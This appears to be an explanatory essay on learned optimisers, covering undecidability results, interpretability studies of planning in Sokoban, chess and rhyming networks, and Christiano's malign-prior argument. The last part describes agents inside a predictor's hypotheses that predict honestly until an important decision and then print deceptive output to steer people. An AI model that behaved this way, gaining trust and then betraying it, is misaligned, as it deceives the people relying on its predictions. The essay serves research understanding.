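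Since c is the same for every Python program, switching to another universal machine adds at most a constant to a program's length. That constant may be large. An interpreter of ten million bits would be more than 4,000 times as long as the maze solver.

The argument requires slightly more than the usual definition of Turing completeness, which concerns only outputs. A class could include a model for every computable function without including one that computes it by search, just as a table can return the same tic-tac-toe moves as a tree search. But in each of the proofs above, the network simulates another machine step by step. When that machine scores candidates and keeps the best, the network carries out those operations too, so it meets the structural definition.

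As an explicit example, Li and Wang note that a single transformer of fixed size could simulate Levin's universal search if its context window were long enough. This search is general-purpose but far too slow to use in practice.

None of this shows how likely a learner is to select an optimiser. The containment argument holds whether the learner returns a program that searches once in a trillion runs or every time.

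It also assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of states, about 2 to the power of 128 billion, so strictly speaking it isn't Turing-complete, but it can still run chess programs. A language model that summarises its old text also has finitely many states, but a window of just 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts.

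The number of steps a model can take per answer and the size of its memory therefore matter more than whether its class is Turing-complete. If a model has 10,000 tokens and needs ten to score a candidate and compare it with the best so far, it can search 1,000 candidates, which is almost 10 bits of optimisation. It would need a hundred times as many tokens to visit the million cells of the earlier maze at one token per cell.

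### A universal machine with 24 table entries

A very simple model can take part in any computation if it can read and write an external store. In 1956 Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be. Yurii Rogozhin later built one with four states and six symbols. Its rule table has at most one entry for each combination of state and symbol, so at most 24. Neary and Woods (2009), in *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, count 22 instructions in Rogozhin's machine, which was the smallest known at the time.

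Each entry in the table either specifies one of six symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of four next states, or halts the machine. That makes 49 options, so the whole table takes about 135 bits. A decision tree can implement the table with five yes-or-no tests, two to identify the state and three to identify the symbol.

On its own, this tree is not an optimiser, because it looks up one entry and stops. If a loop connects it to an unlimited tape that holds a suitably encoded search program, the combined system runs the search, though every step still goes through the same small tree. Whether the system is an optimiser therefore depends on whether we count only the tree as the system or also the tape and the loop.

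The search in this example comes from a program that somebody had to put on the tape. A learner that chooses only the 24 entries and starts with a tape of ordinary data has far fewer ways to produce a search. Anyone assessing a small model with external memory should therefore check what the memory contains at the start and what can write to it later.

Such tiny machines are also slow. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), the smallest ones long seemed to take exponentially longer than the machines they simulate. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* improved the bound for the machines of Minsky, Rogozhin and others to about t⁸(log t)⁴ steps for a computation of t steps. This is polynomial, but t⁸ alone is 10²⁴ when t = 1,000. A 24-entry table with a tape is universal in theory but too slow for any search of practical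 interest.

The same question about boundaries arises with large language models. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and prompted it to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, where the model served as the machine's 30-entry transition table.

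*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that programs outside the model did part of the computation by parsing its text. It describes a system without these parsers, in which the model reads two symbols at a time and follows 2,027 rules. Cui and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the surrounding software can run Python programs, so the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the language model does.

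### Why optimisers cannot in general be filtered out

No general method can remove the optimisers from a universal class before training. The usual argument relies on Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to inner alignment, which it defines as whether an arbitrary model's outputs satisfy some alignment criterion.

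Rice's theorem doesn't cover the structural definition of an optimiser, because two programs can behave identically even if only one of them searches. But we can adapt the theorem's standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces. The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program M will ever stop on a given input w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

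Given M and w, we write a new program that takes a maze as input. It first runs M on w. If M halts, the program then finds the shortest route through the maze by breadth-first search. It searches for a route exactly when M halts on w, so a reliable test for whether programs search for good answers to their inputs would solve the halting problem. (M may run a search of its own, but it never sees the maze, so that search isn't for a route through it.)

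A variation of this program always answers, so it can't be rejected on the grounds that it might not. Its input is a tic-tac-toe position followed by any number of blanks. The program runs M on w for one step per blank. If M has halted by then, the program finds a perfect move by tree search. Otherwise it looks the move up in a table. If the search and the table break ties the same way, the program's answers are the same whether or not M ever halts. But there is an input on which it runs a tree search if and only if M halts on w.

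This limits what one can expect from Melo and colleagues' proposal that developers should require AI models to halt and should build them from a finite set of operations that people have proved to be aligned. The tic-tac-toe program always halts, so halting alone doesn't make optimisers detectable. Building from approved operations doesn't exclude search either, unless the proof also covers how they combine, because 1,023 individually harmless comparisons can pick the best of 1,024 plans.

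Undecidability applies only to methods that must work for every program, so narrower methods remain possible. If input length and running time are both limited, a developer could in principle run a model on every input and inspect each step, but inputs of 1,000 bits would require about 10³⁰¹ runs. For some classes, such as lookup tables, a single proof covers every model.

Developers can also use a filter that is allowed to reject harmless programs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) mentions formal verification, which proves properties of particular programs, as a productive way to work on reduced versions of undecidable problems. A filter could accept only programs that come with a proof that they don't search. If search is defined precisely enough for such proofs, the filter would never let an optimiser through, but it would also reject every harmless program for which nobody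 had found a proof.

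## What has been found inside trained networks: planning and search

A proof that some set of weights performs a search doesn't show that training finds those weights. To check whether trained networks search, researchers look inside them, usually in two steps. First, they train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given input). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Second, they intervene by changing the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

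The main rival explanation for apparent planning is that the network relies on stored heuristics and never compares alternatives. The evidence against this is strongest for a small network that plays a box-pushing game.

### A network that plans routes for boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes and an open area of 8 by 8 squares. The reward is 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for placing a box, minus 0.1 per step.

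DRC(3,3), a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. It learns by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Guez and colleagues nevertheless found that it solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters and looked for plans in its activations. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box from each square. It got at least 90% of these pushes right 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate a different push, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried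 all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck.

Six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that circling gives the network time to improve its plan. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles, and agents trained with a smaller penalty for standing still often stood still instead of circling.

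Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar network on two sets of 200 hand-made levels, each with a short and a long solution. The network normally took the short one. By adding vectors from their probes to the last layer's activations, they made the agent walk the longer way in 98.8% of attempts on one set and push a box the longer way in 80.6% on the other. Random vectors of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. During training, the network began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time its plans could be decoded reliably with the probes.

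These results count against the simplest heuristic explanation, because a network that had only rules for the next move would have no long-term plan to edit. But a network could also improve a single plan by correcting it repeatedly, without comparing it with another. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, which is close to the structural definition of an optimiser. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The researchers found no representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

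### How the routes compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found most of the missing parts by reading the network's weights. The network stores its working state in 96 channels, each with one number per square, and they found that 59 of these hold the plan. For instance, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the difference.

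Suppose a target is two squares below and two to the right of a box, with nothing in the way. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The network first marks squares next to the box and the target, then extends the marked paths one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, so a slight advantage grows until one route is left. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

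They also tested the erasing step. In a level where one path ran into a wall, they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. In a larger test, the same change stopped dead-end paths from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and connections.

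Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist, meaning mesa-optimizers that pursue a goal by acting in an environment. Their case is weakest on how the network scores routes, because the strength of a route's activation doesn't reflect the route's length, although every step reduces the reward. In one test they gave the network two partly drawn routes for a box, one 7 squares long and one 13, each with two squares still to fill in. The network chose the longer route, though the six extra pushes alone reduced the reward by 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left to fill in and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

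The network usually finds short routes because they join up first, so the choice is closer to a race than to a comparison of finished plans. The researchers describe this as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. Their account leaves some behaviour unexplained, including how the network decides when to switch between boxes and why small, irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan. The findings are good evidence that the network searches over routes for a single box, but much weaker evidence that it searches over solutions to a whole level.

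### Look-ahead in chess networks

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues reported that a transformer could play chess at close to grandmaster level without search. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), this line of work trains networks on a conventional chess engine's values for each move. "Without search" means that no program around the network plays out possible moves, though the network itself might still do something similar in a single pass.

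Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with a tree search. They studied only the part of the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each square as a token. Even without the tree search, it reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess and was at least as strong as a model from Ruoss and colleagues.

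The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. The best line in each puzzle had at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. They then replaced the network's activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in layer 10 to the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the 61 squares not directly involved, the most influential had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

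One attention head often passed information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first move. Setting a single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also decoded the player's next move with 92% accuracy. Rules based only on the current position would not obviously produce this pattern, so the evidence for look-ahead is strong.

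Showing search would also require evidence that the network considers an alternative line and compares the two. Jenner and colleagues tested the best line, in positions chosen because they were likely to need look-ahead. These positions made up only 2.5% of the original puzzles, mainly because the weaker network could already solve many of the others. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

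Later work makes full search look less likely. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism still operated in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. But the correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted towards safer play. Steering the network away from safer play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

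Leela has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network had chosen. A search that picked whichever of the two moves had the higher estimate would almost always have chosen correctly. The network had learned a suitable score but didn't use it in this way when it picked a move.

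*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how a newer Leela network handles different candidate moves. The researchers split the network's computation into interpretable features and took the 100 with the most influence on each of its two preferred moves. On average, the two sets had roughly 13 features in common, or 7% of the features in the combined set. The network therefore seems to assess moves in parallel, using mostly separate features. The design of its final layer makes this more likely, because it calculates each move's score only from the squares where the move starts and ends.

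In one position, White could checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Interventions showed that the network had used relevant facts, such as a bishop's control of the mating square and a rook's failure to defend it. But removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the mate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have played the queen move with or without the pawn. In this one position, at least, the network seems to have added up learned considerations instead of testing moves.

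According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Leela's network learns to reproduce how often a tree search visited each move in recorded games. This training is compatible with the network using look-ahead in some positions and heuristics in others.

### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, but a rhyming line is easier to write if its last word is chosen early. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in this way. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, its activations represented possible final words, and suppressing or replacing these representations changed how the line ended. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the tested prompts, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

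*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families. It required evidence of both forward planning, where the model represents the target rhyme by the end of the first line, and backward planning, where the model chooses words in the second line that make the rhyme easier to reach. The paper reports evidence of such planning across these models, and mechanisms that resemble those in Haiku.

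Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in the network where a probe can decode the coming rhyme and places where swapping in activations from a different rhyme redirects the ending. Only a successful swap shows that the stored rhyme influences what the model writes.

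Even a successful swap doesn't show that the model searches. The model may retrieve a suitable word or sound from memory and keep it, so that it influences each word of the line. Haiku's activations can represent more than one possible ending, and these would be the candidates for a search. To show a search, researchers would also need to find a score for each ending and a step that uses the scores to reject the worse ones.

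### Tiny networks applied many times

Working in steps is more useful for puzzles such as Sudoku, because filling one cell restricts many others. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a small recurrent model with two networks and 27 million parameters. It was designed for Sudoku, for finding the best path through 30-by-30 mazes, and for ARC-AGI, a test in which a model has to infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

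In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced it with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that runs repeatedly on the same puzzle. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, above most large language models of the time. Language models have since overtaken it on ARC-AGI-1, but its results are still interesting here because such a small network has little room to store answers.

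The repetition helps more on some puzzles than on others. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several such networks with one that had no recurrence. The recursive networks did far better on Sudoku and mazes, with top scores of 98.4% and 84.7% respectively, but the network without recurrence was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. All of them did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, where the best score was 11.7% even with two attempts per puzzle.

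A high ARC-AGI score is poor evidence that repetition produces a search, because other parts of the method also raise the score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that analyses of the earlier two-network model attributed much of its performance to training on altered copies of each puzzle and to correcting the network at many intermediate steps. The original results for the Tiny Recursive Model also relied on combining several answers to each test puzzle.

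The Sudoku and maze results are better evidence that the networks carry out long step-by-step procedures. But accuracy doesn't reveal which procedure a network has learned. A network could solve many Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly crossing out digits that can't go in a cell, without comparing possible solutions. An experiment like the one on Sokoban, which found competing routes and cut the connections between them, could distinguish search from this kind of elimination.

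### Where transformers fail to learn graph search

The clearest negative results come from graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to work out which points are connected. The researchers could generate practically unlimited examples, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. With the right mix of examples, the transformers did learn to compute the set of points reachable from each point, working on all points at once and enlarging the sets at each layer. The number of points covered could therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, as in the theoretical constructions that join short paths into longer ones.

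But training became less successful as the graphs grew, and neither adding parameters nor letting the models write out intermediate steps solved the problem. This is evidence that simply making a transformer bigger won't produce a robust search procedure, at least when it is trained on this task from scratch.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the number of links between the two points that are furthest apart. Three layers, for example, can handle a diameter of 27. Training favours the exact method if most training graphs are within the limit, and a heuristic based on how many links each point has if most exceed it.

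Standard transformers also learned the exact method when the training graphs were restricted to those within the depth limit. Some failures therefore come from training on graphs that are beyond the limit for the model's depth, rather than from a general inability to learn search, although the limit still applies.

The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers reach almost perfect accuracy on grids but generalise poorly on graphs made of separate chains. It suggests this is because a model can assign simple coordinates to the points of a grid and use them to infer whether a path exists. Success on a grid may therefore come from comparing positions rather than tracing a path.

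The exact method finds every reachable point but doesn't rank the points or the routes to them, so even this method isn't an optimiser in the structural sense. A transformer that also kept the length of the shortest route to each point would be much closer to being one.

### How much of a search each network contains

The table sets out which parts of a search researchers have found in each network so far, so "not shown" does not mean absent.

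| Network | Candidates | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Competing routes for a box | Strength of each route, which ignores its length | The stronger route suppresses the other |
| Leela's move network | Legal moves, with mostly separate features | One number per move, from look-ahead and heuristics | The highest number, in the final output |
| Language models writing couplets | Possible endings, in Haiku | Not shown | Not shown |
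| Recursive puzzle networks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Graph-search transformers | Reachable points | None found | None found |

The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting the structural definition, and meets it in full if the strength of a route counts as a score. A good reason to count it is that changing the numbers at a wall from negative to positive made the network plan just as readily through the wall, much as flipping a sign in a tree search makes it play to lose. On that reading, the objective is something like "find a route that reaches the target without hitting a wall". The transformer layers that fit a line to examples also meet the definition.

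Choosing the move with the highest score does not make Leela's network an optimiser, since an ordinary image classifier chooses a label the same way and is not one. The network would clearly qualify if it scored each move by comparing several continuations, but nobody has shown that it does. The chess evidence therefore shows that the network looks ahead, and the rhyme evidence shows only that a model can settle on an ending in advance.

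None of these studies found a general search that could take on a new kind of objective and look for plans to achieve it. The Sokoban network plans only routes on a grid, and it fails on simple zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares unless researchers strengthen some of its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal.

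The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that large models contain no general search. In Sokoban and chess, researchers could guess where to look because the networks store information about a square in the activations for that square. They also knew from conventional game programs what a search should look like. A language model's plan to win an argument or finish a software project would have no board squares to match it to, so the same methods could easily miss it.

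## Solomonoff induction and the argument that its prior is malign

In each of these experiments, training selected a single model. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, instead uses every program that a universal machine can run and gives each a weight. Its hypothesis space therefore contains optimisers. It is still an open question how much weight they get and whether they could use it to steer the predictions.

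### A prior over every program

The weights define the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. A program of l bits has a weight of 2^−l, and the prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. This probability is also the chance that the machine prints the string when its input is a series of coin flips (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). For example, coin flips produce a particular ten-bit program once in 1,024 tries on average.

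*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of predicting the next bit after 0101 by comparing the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far: a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. The first has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the second, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If the next bit is 1, the first program is ruled out and the second makes all later predictions.

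No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Sterkenburg gives a proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Computers can approximate Solomonoff's predictions by running more programs for longer. These approximations converge, but there is no general way to tell how far off they still are.

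The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, because the length of the shortest program for a given sequence can differ by any amount, depending on which machines are compared. Priors based on different machines can therefore give very different predictions from the same small amount of data.

### A limit on total error

The main attraction of Solomonoff induction is a limit on its total error. The usual measure of error is log loss, which equals log₂(1/p) bits when the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came next. The loss is 1 bit if p was 50%, and 10 bits if p was 1 in 1,024.

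The bound holds because the prior probability of a sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all programs give it, and this sum is at least as large as any one term. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed that of a program with weight w by at most log₂(1/w). A program of K bits has weight 2^−K, so the limit is K bits.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the data exactly, its loss is zero, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is. That allows 1,000 predictions that give the true outcome a probability of 50%, or 100 that give it a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The bound doesn't restrict when these errors happen.

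The same proof works if every program gets some positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1, so the guarantee doesn't depend on giving shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

### What weighting by length does to optimisers

Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so 100 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Adding an optimiser to a program that already predicts well therefore makes the program's weight negligible, unless the optimiser shortens the rest of the program by at least its own length.

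A program that searches for an answer can have more weight than one that stores it. The earlier maze solver is about 13,450 bits shorter than the stored route, so if the maze is already part of the data, the solver has about 2^13,450 times the weight. Its running time doesn't affect this, because the universal prior, unlike speed priors, doesn't penalise slow programs.

The maze solver is an optimiser because its own instructions carry out the search. A program that isn't an optimiser can still simulate a world in which optimisers arise. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has a grid of cells. At each step, a cell is alive if it had three live neighbours, or if it was already alive and had two. A program that runs the game applies this rule to every cell without comparing candidates, so it isn't an optimiser in the structural sense. If creatures with goals evolved on the grid, they would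 be optimisers, even though the program contains only the rule and a starting pattern.

### Christiano's argument, step by step

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such creatures could make the universal prior "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs would distort its predictions to serve their own goals. Xu later set out the argument in more detail.

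Suppose we want to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room around them. Others might simulate the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then pick out the typing. Simulating the universe takes far more computation than simulating a room but may take a shorter program, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. Another program might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

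An indirect program like that last one can be the shortest. Xu imagines a language called python^10, which ignores letters and digits outside quotation marks unless they appear ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Writing out Python's "exec" command in this style and giving it ordinary Python code in quotation marks takes 66, and the saving grows quickly for longer programs. Nearly all the shortest programs would therefore run as ordinary Python and bypass any safeguards in python^10.

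The argument starts from worlds with simple laws, which short programs can simulate for a very long time. In some of these worlds, agents evolve, spread and discover their world's laws. If these laws are simple enough, the agents can work out that their world contributes to the universal prior, and that someone elsewhere might base decisions on that prior.

A program that simulates a world also has to specify an output channel, which is what it prints, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. Xu's example for our universe is a program that, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Anyone able to move the iron could control the output. That program is too long to have much weight, so agents would look for simpler channels, such as cells near their world's starting pattern, and could use many at once.

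To gain influence, the agents must print a sequence that somebody is trying to predict, so they study what other universes are probably like, choose a predictor whose decisions matter, and print the data it will receive. As long as their output matches that data, their program keeps its weight while inaccurate ones drop out. When an important decision arrives, they print the continuation that will lead to the outcome they want. For instance, if people used the predictor to decide which program to write next, the agents could steer them towards one that recreated the agents in our universe.

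### Counting the bits

The agents' influence depends on how long their program is compared with programs that fit the same data by modelling our universe directly. A direct program has to describe our universe and locate the sensor that supplies the data. The agents' program has to describe their world, an output channel and their choice of target. The choice of target adds to the program's effective length because a channel carries only one sequence at a time, so agents with many possible targets have only a small chance of choosing any particular one.

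Suppose the honest program needs 800 bits for our universe and 400 to locate the sensor, or 1,200 in total. If the agents' world and channel take 128 bits, and choosing at random among 2^1,000 targets adds 1,000, their total is 1,128 bits and they have 2^72 times the honest program's weight. With 2^1,100 targets, their total is 1,228 bits and the honest program has 2^28 times their weight. These invented figures show how sensitive the result is to small differences in length.

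The agents can reduce the number of bits needed to specify a target by being selective. Xu suggests that they would care only about predictors whose universal machine gives the agents' own world a short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion. They would also ignore all but the most important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these restrictions make each remaining target a billion to a trillion times more likely, which saves 30 to 40 bits. An honest program gets no such saving, because it has to locate one sensor among all the places in our universe, important or not. Participants in the debate call the agents' advantage the "anthropic update".

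Xu also estimates the length of a program for a world with agents, using the Game of Life:

| Part of the program | Estimated length |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game | About 4 to 6 bytes in the most suitable language, up to 96 in others |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes, one bit for each cell of an 8 by 8 square |
| Rule for reading the output | 2 bytes |

This adds up to about 16 bytes, and Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. He estimates that a predictor would have seen a million bytes or more of data before an important decision. He concludes that a program long enough to fit the data would have plenty of room for the agents' world.

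Xu acknowledges that these are very rough guesses. He cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but both are far simpler than intelligent life. The figure for the rules is based on whichever programming language suits those rules best, on the assumption that the agents would target predictors that use that language.

The figure of a million bytes is even less informative, because a program that fits a million bytes of data can be much shorter than the data. An honest program also has to fit the same data. The argument depends on the difference in length between the two programs, which these estimates don't give.

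### Why malign programs needn't be longer

Adding a betrayal to an honest program makes it longer. If the instruction to print false bits after a certain date takes 50 bits, the altered program has about a quadrillionth of the original's weight. But a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign may not be built this way, so it may not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly.

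But Xu points out that the agents' program needs no such instruction. The agents predict accurately at first and deceive later because this serves their goals, which follow from the laws and starting pattern of their world, so it would take extra code to keep them honest.

The "malign implies complex" objection therefore fails against Christiano's argument. But this only shows that, once a program contains the agents' world, their betrayal doesn't make it any longer. An honest program could still be much shorter than the shortest program for a world with suitable agents.

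### Whether the agents could find a target

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2024. Since the universal prior is uncomputable, agents inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate only predictors that use a computable substitute. For practical reasons, such a substitute would probably favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate the history of a universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The agents could influence the true prior, but they could only work out who was using the substitute, over which they would have little influence.

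The agents also face a timing problem. If they fully simulate a predictor that runs their program, the simulation includes a slower simulation of themselves. By the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment will be long past in their own world.

A commenter replied that the agents don't need a full simulation, because they could reason about predictors in general terms and skip most of the detail. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, some chess programs choose good moves even though they model the later part of the game as random play.

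nostalgebraist answered that the errors might not stay small. An approximate predictor could contain agents who reason about a cruder approximation, which contains agents who reason about a cruder one still. Neither side had a mathematical model that could settle this. The reply makes the attack conceivable, but anyone who claims that a practical predictor is vulnerable still has to specify how it approximates the prior, and show that slow simulated worlds keep enough weight to matter.

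### Rival agents and awkward channels

If many worlds contain agents with different goals, their efforts might cancel out. Xu answers that one world could easily dominate because weight falls steeply with program length. A world whose program is ten bits shorter than the next shortest has 1,024 times the weight. Agents with different values would also care about different decisions. Even if 100 equally simple worlds contained agents with conflicting goals, the agents could agree that those in each world would act with a probability of 1%. The penalty for each world's agents would be only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, though they would have to reach the agreement without communicating.

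The agents may also be unable to control the simplest channels. A program that prints the state of a cell from the first moment will produce a huge amount of output before any agents exist. But a program that correctly models our world has much the same problem, because it has to skip billions of years before anyone builds the sensor. Both programs can specify a late starting time in few bits, since some very large numbers have short descriptions. A channel that prints a cell's state at every step may also change too fast for the agents to compute their message as they go. They would have to prepare it in advance and then broadcast it, which the physics of their world might not allow.

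The attack also takes computing power that the agents could use for other things, and it takes more if they have to simulate the history of other universes in fine detail to find out who will use the prior. Xu suggests exploiting this by making the choice of universal machine depend on precise historical facts. That would make it much harder for the agents to target versions of the prior that favour their own world, an advantage he estimates at 20 to 30 bits. The defence would fail against agents with enough computing power to simulate the history anyway.

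If every civilisation reasons that the universal prior is too dangerous to use, nobody gains by influencing it, so there may be no attack. But this protection depends on civilisations taking the argument seriously, and it would fail if some used the prior without knowing about the problem.

### A predictor that leaves itself out of the world

Cole Wyeth had long been sceptical of Christiano's argument but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that if the evidence really suggested that a predictor was in a simulation, taking that possibility into account would be good reasoning rather than an exploitable weakness.

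He came to see that the universal prior leaves out our knowledge that any predictor we build will be a computer inside our world, with data from sensors attached to it. The prior gives no special weight to such data, so they could just as well describe the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A program that models our world directly therefore has to use bits to specify a sensor that belongs to a decision-maker on an inhabited planet. The agents avoid using most of these bits because they care only about targeting decision-makers. If this omission is a mistake in the prior, the agents can exploit it.

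But Wyeth doubts that the saving gives the agents a large advantage, because the hypothesis that contains them must also specify the laws of their own world. Running many simulations doesn't multiply their weight either, because picking out one among a trillion generally takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion. Wei Dai had argued, in a reply Wyeth quotes, that each simulation could weigh about as much as the real universe, so together they would far outweigh it.

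The two also disagreed about how evidence would affect the agents' weight over time. Wyeth thought that each important moment that passes without interference is evidence that nobody will interfere, though a predictor might take many years to learn this. Wei Dai argued that the simulators could keep their weight by ending simulations they had already intervened in and starting new ones from an untouched copy of history.

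Wyeth lists many other conditions for the attack. The agents' world has to be simple and produce intelligent life without specific instructions. This has to happen fairly early, because a very late moment may take too many bits to specify. The agents have to care strongly about universes they can never reach, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with other such worlds. The universe under attack has to be computable, and its predictor has to be able to reason about the attackers. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

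In the comments, one reader suggested that a predictor could make the attack pointless by refusing on principle to do what simulators want. Another replied that a malign hypothesis would appear to the predictor as an ordinary belief about what happens next, not as a threat, and every decision rule has to start from some beliefs. This is a good reply for a system that acts directly on its predictions, though a more capable system might examine why it holds a belief before acting on it.

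### The same problem without Solomonoff induction

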